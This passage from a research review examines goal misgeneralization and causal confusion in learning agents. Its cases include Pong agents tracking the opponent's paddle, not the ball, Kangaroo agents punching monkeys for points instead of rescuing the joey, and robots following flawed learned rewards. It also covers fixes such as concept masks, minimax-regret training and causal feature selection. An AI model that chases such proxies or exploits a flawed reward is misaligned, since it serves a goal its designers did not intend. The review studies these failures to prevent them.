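When an agent plans, its behaviour depends heavily on the reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For instance, if somebody leaves a laptop out of a robot arm's reward features, a better planner may find a shorter path directly over the laptop.

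### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The closest direct test of whether people can correct an agent's goal by editing its features comes from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, called SCoBots, make decisions in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour.
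2. Fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. After training, software converts the network into a decision tree that a person can read.

A person can apply a hard mask to named concepts by deleting any object, property or relation before training. The person can also use the concepts to define an additional reward.

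In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The decision tree of a trained SCoBot showed that the agent positioned its paddle by its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, and in a recording of random play, the heights of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable cue. A soft penalty might work poorly against such a proxy, as it did with the bowl that was easier to see than the cup.

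Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent, which kept playing, and tested agents they had trained on the ordinary game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network using the image | 16.4 | No better than random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | No better than random play |
| SCoBot trained without the opponent | 17.5 | Can still play |
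| Human | 14.6 | |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

The problem was not visible in the ordinary scores, which barely changed when the researchers fixed it. It was not visible in importance maps either, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were playing sensibly. A map can show that a network responds to the ball without showing how the network uses it.

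This is good evidence that readable concepts help people find and remove a proxy, but weaker evidence that choosing features prevents one. The researchers deleted the opponent after discovering that the agent relied on it. Someone choosing features in advance might well have kept it, because a good player aims where the opponent is not. The edited agents managed without this information by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch. Pong allows that strategy, but an agent in another game might need to know where its opponent is.

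Hiding the opponent is also an imperfect test of goals. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle has nothing to follow once the paddle disappears, so its failure looks like incompetence rather than pursuit of the wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, but their result fits causal confusion at least as well.

In another version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so the proxy is still available but wrong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of image-based agent on this version. The score of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, fell from 19 to −15, and that of PPO, the method used to train the SCoBots, fell from 18 to −15. An agent trained with IMPALA started out weaker but dropped only from 9 to 6,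 so it evidently relied much less on the opponent. Even here, the score does not distinguish a losing agent that lined up with the motionless paddle from one that just moved badly. Researchers would have to record where the agent put its own paddle to tell the difference.

### What deleting concepts did in other games

In the game Kangaroo, agents learned the wrong goal because of the reward, not their features. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the young kangaroo, and agents with this reward completed the level every time.

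In a skiing game where the skier should pass between pairs of flags, researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance to the next pair. The agent learned to stop between the flags. Adding a second reward for speed fixed this and raised the average score from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human. The first reward used a relevant feature but still produced the wrong goal, because a list of features does not determine how to combine them.

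Deleting concepts can also make an agent worse. In Boxing, the guided SCoBots scored 69.0, while those with every concept scored 97.1. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) found the same pattern in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. The earlier experiments took perfect object positions from the game's memory, but they used a learned detector instead. They also converted the networks into sets of if-then rules rather than decision trees. The table shows average scores for their larger networks with the full and shortened lists of concepts.

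| Source of positions | Policy | Pong, full | Pong, shortened | Boxing, full | Boxing, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Game memory | Rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Learned detector | Network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Learned detector | Rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

In Pong, the shorter list mainly helped the software extract rules that worked. In Boxing, it lowered the score in every row, which suggests that the people who shortened the list removed something useful. Each average covers only five games. All the scores come from the ordinary versions of Pong and Boxing, so they measure how much performance the agent loses when features are deleted, not whether deleting them protects against proxies.

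Blüml and colleagues tested agents more broadly on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. About 130 people also played 15 of the games, and their scores rose on the altered versions of 13. The agents' scores mostly fell. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. DQN's score dropped from 27 to 0 in that variation. Cars are relevant in the original game, so a correct mask would have kept them.

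SCoBots lost the least overall, about 20% of their score. Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels were unaffected by colour changes, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores. This is roughly what the argument about walls and coins predicts. Removing irrelevant visual details protects an agent from changes in appearance, but not from having learned the wrong use of a relevant object. Some of these agents receive images with everything but the objects masked out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), which introduced that method, also notes that too much compression may discard details the task needs.

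### Telling the agent its goal in words

A person can also give the agent a statement of the goal as an input, instead of using the goal to choose features. Starace (2023) pursued this idea in a master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, with simulated agents that receive instructions such as "go to the key". Starace argues that a reward describes a task poorly because the same reward can fit several tasks, and that this ambiguity can lead to causal confusion. Words can be more specific. In CoinRun, an agent would earn the same rewards in training for following "get the coin" or "go to the right", but the two instructions describe different goals.

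The agent still has to learn what the words refer to. If every training level has the instruction "get the coin" and a coin on the right, the agent can ignore the instruction or treat it as a command to go right. Language can help if other levels connect words with objects, for example by pairing "get the key" with keys in every direction. The agent may then learn to approach whatever object the instruction names. This again requires variety in training, but the variety can come from other tasks, which may be easier to collect than levels with the coin in other places.

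A model that understands ordinary language can still fail to follow an explicit instruction. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, an earlier large language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to request the values of unknown variables. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

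Researchers can also use language models to evaluate an agent's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent in the usual way in the same maze, with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, and paused after two thirds of its 75 million steps. They then gave 300 recorded runs and a description of the game to GPT-4 and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

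GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, so the researchers recorded 158 runs in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. From these they made 1,800 pairs and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. It tended to choose whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the game's own reward for the rest of the agent's training. This took place in the original mazes, so the agent never trained with the cheese outside its usual region.

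Nait El Barj and Sautory tested ten sizes of that region. The new reward model improved performance with randomly placed cheese at seven sizes, most of all at size 4, and made no difference at the other three. The agents still earned the maximum reward in their training mazes. The researchers seem to have trained only one agent with each reward at each size, so some of the variation may be chance.

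The new reward model did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. This agrees with the argument about restricted rewards. The reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese away from the corner, but the policy was training in mazes where it was always there, so both goals still led to the same behaviour. The method also required mazes with moved cheese for GPT-4 to judge. A designer who has such mazes, and can give the ordinary reward in them, could just train the agent there. Nait El Barj and Sautory have in mind cases where such training is impossible.

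### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments shows whether people can stop an agent from pursuing the wrong goal by choosing its features in advance. A test of this would have to put the intended goal and the proxy in different places and let the agent reach either one, so that its choice reveals which it pursues. Hiding the opponent in Pong doesn't give the agent that choice, because it removes the proxy.

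People would also have to choose the features before anybody knows the proxy, whereas the researchers who edited the Pong agent had already seen its decision tree. Experimenters could give participants the rules of the game and a few training levels, then finalize the masks before building the test levels. Several participants should choose features independently, because one careful expert's mask is weak evidence of what others would include or leave out.

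An agent's competence should be measured separately from its goal. Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it finished the level but missed the coin. Brown and Young gave each agent 100 attempts with every pair of objects and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording "neither" keeps an agent that got lost from being mistaken for one with a different goal.

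Their results also suggest varying when the mask is introduced. When they trained agents on one goal and then on another, the agents kept preferences from the first stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. A mask introduced after an agent has learned a proxy may therefore work less well than the same mask used from the beginning.

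Researchers could test this in the maze game. Suppose the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, with a blue banner above it. If people were asked which features matter, they would presumably keep the mouse, the walls and the cheese, and drop the banner. In the test mazes, the cheese is in one corner, the banner is in another, and the upper right corner is empty. The mouse then ends each run at the cheese, at the banner, in the empty upper right corner or somewhere else.

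The comparison should include unmasked agents, and unmasked agents trained with the cheese moved in 2% of mazes, because that little variety helped a lot in CoinRun. It could also include minimax-regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues found more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on random levels. If the argument about walls and directions is right, the masks will stop visits to the banner but not visits to the empty corner.

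## Can a learner find out what matters without being told?

A person who names the relevant features adds information that the demonstrations lack. A learner can sometimes get that information in other ways, such as by trying different masks or training in situations where the shortcut fails. People then don't have to judge which features matter, but they do have to provide something else, such as a reward or a simulator.

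### Choosing a mask by trial

De Haan and colleagues imagine two driving policies cloned from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both reproduce the recorded driving, but only the second drives well when put in control of a car. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

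The same thing happened in their experiments when they added the previous action to a policy's input. The five simulated tasks were MountainCar (getting a car up a hill), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot), and three Atari games. With the extra information, cloning needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with more information predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower.

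Their remedy is to search for the right mask. A mask either keeps or hides each feature, so every additional feature doubles the number of possible masks, and n features allow 2ⁿ. Two features give four masks, while 30 give more than a billion. Nobody can train a billion policies, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network to work with any mask. For each training example, the software draws a random mask G, a list of ones and zeros, and minimises

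ℓ(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A)

where X is the list of features, A is the expert's action and ℓ measures the error. The product X ⊙ G sets the hidden features to zero. The network f also receives G itself, so it can act differently under each mask.

To choose a mask by trial, the software runs the policy with one mask for a whole episode and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the mask, with one weight per feature, and then favours masks with high predicted rewards. With n features, this requires estimating n weights instead of a separate reward for each of the 2ⁿ masks.

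Suppose the cup robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cup and 0 otherwise, and the cup and bowl stand apart during the trials. The robot earns 1 only with the mask that keeps the cup and hides the bowl. Its reward averages 0.5 across masks that keep the cup and 0 across masks that hide it, so the cup's weight is 0.5. By the same calculation, the bowl's weight is −0.5, so the software correctly drops the bowl.

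If the bowl stands beside the cup in the trials as well, every mask that keeps at least one of them earns 1. Both weights are then 0.5, and the software keeps both features. The brake light is easier to detect as spurious, because once the learner is driving, the light depends on the learner's braking instead of the expert's. A robot's actions do not separate a bowl from a cup in this way, so somebody has to move the bowl.

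In MountainCar and Hopper, the trials identified the correct mask and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. GAIL, an imitation method that compares the learner's whole runs with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper.

De Haan and colleagues also tested a version that needs no reward. It finds the situations where different masks lead to the most different actions and asks the expert what to do there. It did better than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations the learner reaches, and used far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But expert queries did not work in the Atari games, which they attribute to agreement with an expert being an imperfect measure of playing well.

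Both versions need a list of separate features, which a camera image does not provide. For the Atari games, the researchers trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing one aspect of the scene. The compression reduced performance somewhat, but the trials then removed the effect of the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown. To test how much separate features matter, the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each number mixed several features. A mask cannot cleanly delete the previous action if the same number also encodes the car's position. After 20 expert queries, the score was −165, compared with −140 for the unscrambled inputs.

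Finding the causes by analysing the recordings would take less effort, but this failed even in MountainCar. Given the previous state and action, the two true causes provided only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of further information about the expert's next action, while the nuisance feature provided 0.027. A standard causal-discovery algorithm would classify all three as irrelevant. The present state seems to add nothing because the past almost completely determines it.

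### Varying how each demonstration starts

The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires no rewards or expert queries, but it does require control over how each demonstration begins. In CartPole, for example, where the expert balances a pole on a moving cart, the software randomizes the initial position, angle and speeds.

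The software then tests each observed feature by looking for a variable in the starting state that is statistically related to both the feature and the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the feature. A feature that guides the expert will pass, because changing the underlying state changes both the feature and the action. A display of the previous action will fail at the start of the run, because the random starting state did not produce it. The test has to use the start because the display does depend on the state later in the run.

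Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, this procedure almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert (an omission error). The proof assumes that the same causes operate throughout the task, that the expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state, that any response comes within a fixed number of steps, and that the probabilities vary smoothly. It does not rule out inclusion errors, although randomising the start can reduce them. In practice, the software has limited data and ignores relationships below a chosen threshold, so it could still mask a weak cause.

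The experiments compared the automatic mask with one made by hand. In CartPole, the colour of a square in the corner of the image showed the previous action. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot showed it. The researchers made the manual mask by covering the corner with a white patch. The automatic mask far outperformed plain cloning in both tasks. It came close to the manual mask in CartPole but did worse than it in Reacher, probably again because the compressed image did not separate the features properly. The comparison favoured the manual mask, because the researchers had added the cues themselves and knew what to cover.

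The method would not help the cup robot much. The bowl's position is part of the starting state, so someone would have to place the cup and the bowl independently before each demonstration. Ordinary cloning could learn the right rule from those demonstrations without a mask.

### The copycat problem

De Haan and Pfrommer both added the previous action to the input, but a policy can often infer it from recent images. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so designers often give a policy several. The changes between them also reveal what the expert just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the previous action makes only one mistake on the recording, when the light turns green, but on the road it would never start moving.

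They found this behaviour in six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions from two successive moments. For Hopper, predicting the next action from earlier ones produced about an eighth as much error for a cloned policy as for the expert. Some HalfCheetah robots with cloned policies never started moving.

Their remedy trains the policy against a second network, the adversary. The policy first condenses its observations into internal features e, and the adversary learns to predict the previous action from them. The policy learns to make this prediction fail. But erasing everything about the previous action would also erase useful information, because the previous action and the right one are usually similar. The adversary therefore receives the right current action too, and training maximises

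H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the current action are known. The policy loses only what the previous action would add. Wen and colleagues also penalise the amount of information in e, which encourages the policy to drop other unnecessary details.

The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

| Robot | Cloning from two moments | Copycat remedy | De Haan's method | DAgger | Expert |
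|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 145 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 474 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 714 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −68 | −15 | −10 |
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | Could not run | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | Could not run | 812 | 4,963 |

DAgger had 1,000 expert queries per robot, except for Humanoid, where it had 500,000. The copycat remedy used only the recordings and came close to DAgger on three of the robots. De Haan's method did worse than plain cloning wherever it could run, even with 100 interactions with the simulator. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's difficulty in separating the features of these more complex inputs. Their own method did not yet significantly improve results with camera images.

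The copycat remedy is itself a form of human specification, because its designers decided that the previous action was the nuisance. Wen and colleagues describe this as using domain knowledge. The designers had to specify unusually little, since one statement covered six robots and applies wherever actions change slowly. An ordinary mask could not express it, because the previous action is not a separate input in these tasks and hiding the earlier observation would also hide the robot's speed.

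### When more comparisons do not help

Another way to supply the missing information is to collect more feedback about results. In preference learning, a person compares pairs of recorded runs, and a reward model learns to give the preferred run a higher score. With r(A) and r(B) as the scores of two runs, the model treats the probability that the person prefers B as

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

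*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 52,326 comparisons per task, covering every pair of 324 runs. The answers came from the simulator's true reward function instead of people, so they contained no human errors. The researchers then trained one policy on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

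| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these failing policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because high speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the training runs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of causal confusion "reward confusion".

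Let d be the distance of the feeding robot's spoon in front of the person's mouth, with negative values behind it. A good reward for bringing the spoon to the mouth is −|d|. In most of the training runs the spoon approached from the front, where −d gives the same values. But at d = −0.2 the correct reward is −0.2, while −d gives +0.2, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

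Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% to 60.3%, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. The additional runs came from the same source and mostly had the same gaps.

Tien and colleagues also removed irrelevant features by hand. The reaching robot performed much better as a result, improving almost in proportion to the number of features removed. Removal did not help the feeding robot, which was misled by the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a feature that any correct mask would keep. The scratching robot's reward model still failed without the irrelevant features, but it improved greatly when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

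Leaving out relevant features also hurt performance. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant features and 4.0% when some were missing. Without information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Tien and colleagues recommend asking people which features matter, where possible, and collecting new comparisons as training proceeds. The feeding robot evidently needed new comparisons, since in some runs it went behind the head.

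### Searching for situations where the proxy fails

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for such situations automatically. Their method leaves the agent's features alone and changes the levels it trains on. It relies on regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. An adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them to reduce it. Hence the name minimax regret. An adversary that chose levels with low returns instead might pick mazes that nobody can solve, which would teach the agent nothing. In those mazes, regret is zero.

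The method addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which maximises the average return. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy if distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward, make up no larger a share of training than the stopping tolerance (0.02 in this example).

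The adversary would instead give this mouse mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is close to 1. A second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the lowest achievable, its average return after deployment is within the same tolerance of the best possible. This holds for any mixture of levels the adversary can choose from, provided that the policy observes the whole level and training comes close to the minimax solution.

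The researchers tested the idea in three maze games and varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with controls at 0% and 100%. In one game the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third, a version of keys-and-chests, had 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the tests. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and keys games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

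With 1% distinguishing levels, every regret-based method succeeded in the corner game. The strongest method edited existing levels to create similar ones and used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. It was robust in all three games at every proportion of distinguishing levels above zero. Real tasks rarely come with such a program, so the researchers also tried using the agent's highest score so far in each level as an estimate of the best possible score. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. Agents rarely get a high score by chance when there are few chests, so the method underestimated their regret in the distinguishing levels.

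Unlike a mask, minimax regret can work even when the proxy is not a removable feature, so it can correct an agent that always runs right or always goes to the corner. It also does not require anyone to identify the proxy beforehand. But it does require a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, and for many household tasks nobody has written one down. Even when there is a reward, Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in those levels.

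The level generator must also be able to produce levels that separate the proxy from the goal. When training had no such levels, the method worked only if its edits could create some. A simulated kitchen where the bowl always spawns beside the cup would never expose the faulty robot. The designer therefore needs to list what can vary instead of what matters. That list is often easier to write, since anyone can see that a bowl can move, but it can also be incomplete.

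### Learning which variables affect one another

Some methods learn a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which others, and build the state abstraction from it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, do this for agents that receive a goal, such as a target position for a block. The software records how the state changes after each action and fits a matrix W of connection strengths by minimising

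(1/2n) · ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ + αh(W)

where X contains n recorded changes. The first term measures how badly the connections predict the variables, the second removes weak connections in the same way as the lasso, and h penalises circular ones. In one task, a black block on the table cannot move and nothing the robot does affects it, so it has no useful connections and the abstraction can filter it out.

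The researchers tested trained agents on altered tasks. The agents had to lift a sphere instead of a cube, wipe a table with more friction, and stack blocks whose shape and colour had changed.

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP, learned graph | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| DSAP, deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP, no state abstraction | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
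| ICIN, which assumes the true graph | 90.1% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| CDL, an earlier learned graph | 77.6% | 62.7% | 59.9% |

A wrong graph lowered success in every task, much as a mistaken human mask would. The comparison with ICIN does not show that learned structure beats given structure, because the two methods differ in many other ways and the gap between their lifting results is within the variation between training runs.

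Wang and colleagues say DSAP's key limitation is that it needs a state already divided into variables. In these experiments the simulator provided the variables, so the software only had to find the connections between them.

A graph of an environment also cannot reveal everything about a task. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), which introduced CDL, explains that a reward can depend on any variable, so an abstraction suitable for every possible task would have to keep every variable. CDL keeps the variables that the agent can control and those that influence them. A light that signals whether the robot should open a drawer or slide a door belongs to neither group, so CDL would drop it unless the designer supplied it as part of the task. CDL would keep both the cup and the bowl, because the robot can move either, but the robot cannot learn which one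 the owner wants by pushing objects around, because that is a fact about the owner.

### Combining human judgement with trials

Describing a task takes a sentence. Running tens of trial episodes is easy in a simulator but slow or dangerous elsewhere. A car that has to learn by trial whether the brake light matters will sometimes fail to brake. Trials make more sense when mistakes are harmless and somebody can measure success, particularly if the likely shortcut is hard for a person to notice.

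A designer can also combine the two approaches. If a person is sure about 25 of 30 features, the five uncertain ones leave only 32 possible masks, down from more than a billion. A robot could try each mask several times. These trials would show which of the five features matter, but they would not catch a mistake among the 25 unless the designer also tested some masks that contradicted the person.

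## Do features chosen by experts hold up better when conditions change?

A designer who lets a person decide whether 25 of 30 features are relevant assumes that the person is right about them. Researchers have tested a similar assumption on a large scale, in prediction tasks rather than robotics. Surveys and hospital records contain many named features, and experts can draw on decades of research to choose among them.

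### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models that use only the causes of an outcome predict it better in a new domain, such as a different population or region. In theory, causes should still predict the outcome when conditions change, while features that are merely correlated with it may not. The 16 yes-or-no tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In the diabetes task, for example, models were trained on white survey respondents and tested on respondents of other races. In the income task, they were trained on data from most of the United States and tested on data from New England.

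Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features by these rules:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the outcome but that the outcome may affect in turn, and features that plausibly affect it.
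- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome.

Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four were causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Adding features such as weight, diet and exercise, which people may change after a diagnosis, brought the arguably causal list to 17. Six features, including high blood pressure, were anti-causal. The hospital mortality task, in which models predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, had 7,491 features. Of these, 1,445 were arguably causal and five were causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, none of them vital signs.

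Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks, and selected the best ones using only data from the training domain. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy inside and outside the training domain, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did better than models with only the causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

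Models using the shorter lists generally didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. The drop was smaller with the causal features in just one task, hospital mortality, where the models using them predicted the same outcome for every patient.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome being predicted, as symptoms are effects of a disease. These features were almost useless on their own, and in two tasks they failed badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

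Some tasks provide stronger evidence than others. In the diabetes task, always giving the most common answer came within about one percentage point of the best model in the new domain, so any feature list had little room to improve on that. In the income task, the gap was roughly 20 points.

### Were the experts' lists wrong?

Nastl and Hardt assumed that they had misclassified some features, and trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check whether this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal list one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these lists did better than the full feature list in the new domain. The random subsets are a weak check, because even the 23 features of the income task have about 8 million subsets. The one-at-a-time tests are more convincing, but they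 cannot rule out mistakes that matter only in combination.

The only exception was ASSISTments, a task that involves predicting whether a student will solve a problem in an online learning tool on the first attempt. Dropping the feature that records which skill the problem tests, such as rounding, improved predictions for new schools. An expert would have kept this feature, the only one worth removing, because the skill obviously affects whether a student gets the answer right.

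Software did not select better features than the experts did. Two standard causal-discovery algorithms identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt regard it as a consequence. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to test them, learning methods designed to find stable causes never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

Nastl and Hardt state that their findings "don't contradict the theory". The theory guarantees that a model using the causes has the smallest worst-case error if the data include every cause, the causes keep producing the outcome in the same way, and the other features may change by any amount. They argue that such data rarely meet these conditions. Causal effects also often vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

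In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the experiments did not really test stable causes. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between domains. The relationship changed a great deal for many features on the causal lists, such as race and place of birth in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance, but barely changed for many features left off the lists. They conclude that the experts mislabelled some features or that unrecorded causes distorted the relationships. A model with all features would then do better because it could use the stable ones the experts had excluded.

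The reply covers only three of the 16 tasks, chosen because they had the largest gaps between the causal and full lists. The relationship between each feature and the outcome is also measured separately, and it can change even when the causes work exactly as before, for instance if two causes become more strongly correlated.

Both papers conclude that the theory's assumptions failed in these data. Machlanski and colleagues fault the experiments for including features without first checking that they were stable. But that check requires outcomes from the new domain, which an expert choosing features in advance doesn't have. Nastl and Hardt made their measurements only after running the experiments. Even if Machlanski and colleagues are right about the cause of the failure, careful experts still picked many unstable features.

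### When does dropping a feature pay?

Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case where selection does help. In a simplified version, x is a cause of the outcome y, and r is one other feature. The two are independent, each has a variance of 1, and

y = x + s·r + noise

where the noise also has a variance of 1. In training, s = 1. With enough data, a linear model that uses both features gives each a weight of 1, and a model that uses x alone gives it a weight of 1 too. If s has a different value at test, the expected squared errors are

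both features: 1 + (s − 1)²

x alone: 1 + s²

| s at test | Both features | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r helps only if s falls below 1/2, so a feature that keeps 60% of its influence in the new domain is still worth using, even though it is unstable. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, using all features was best unless only the anti-causal features shifted and the shift was strong.

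Deleting r in this example loses information that x lacks, whereas deleting the bowl's position loses none, because it only duplicated the cup's. The results from surveys and hospital records are therefore weak evidence against masks that remove exact duplicates.

Suppose there are ten features like r instead of one, and three of them reverse at test while seven stay the same. Using every feature gives an error of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, using x alone gives 1 + 10 = 11, and dropping only the three that reverse gives 1 + 3 = 4. If only two reverse, using every feature gives an error of 9, which is lower than the 11 from using x alone. So using only a short list of causes can give a larger error than using every feature, and an expert who can name the few unreliable features does better than either.

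Experts may not know in advance which features will change, but a few labelled examples from the new domain can help. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, use skin cancer diagnosis as an example. Suppose two groups of patients differ in skin tone, and an expert knows that one symptom varies with skin tone but is unsure whether another symptom changes too. The expert can supply two lists of features, one with the uncertain symptom and one without. The software trains a model on each list using the plentiful data from the first group, then uses a few diagnosed patients from the second group to choose between the two models.

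Kostin and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the number of new examples needed to choose reliably between the two models is inversely proportional to the difference between their errors. In the example with one r, that difference is |1 − 2s|, which is 3 when s = −1 and 0.2 when s = 0.4. The second case requires about 15 times as many examples, although a wrong choice does less harm. Expert knowledge is thus most useful when conditions change a lot. Their method also compares each candidate with a model trained only on the new examples, and rejects candidates that are clearly worse.

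### Naming the nuisance instead of the causes

Naming something that should not matter is often easier than listing every cause. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme simulated case in which shape determines the right label, and colour matches that label 98% of the time in training but only 2% at test. A model that uses only shape is about 85% accurate in both, while an ordinarily trained model falls from about 99% in training to 14% at test. The change in colour is equivalent to s = −1, and such a complete reversal is probably rare outside simulations.

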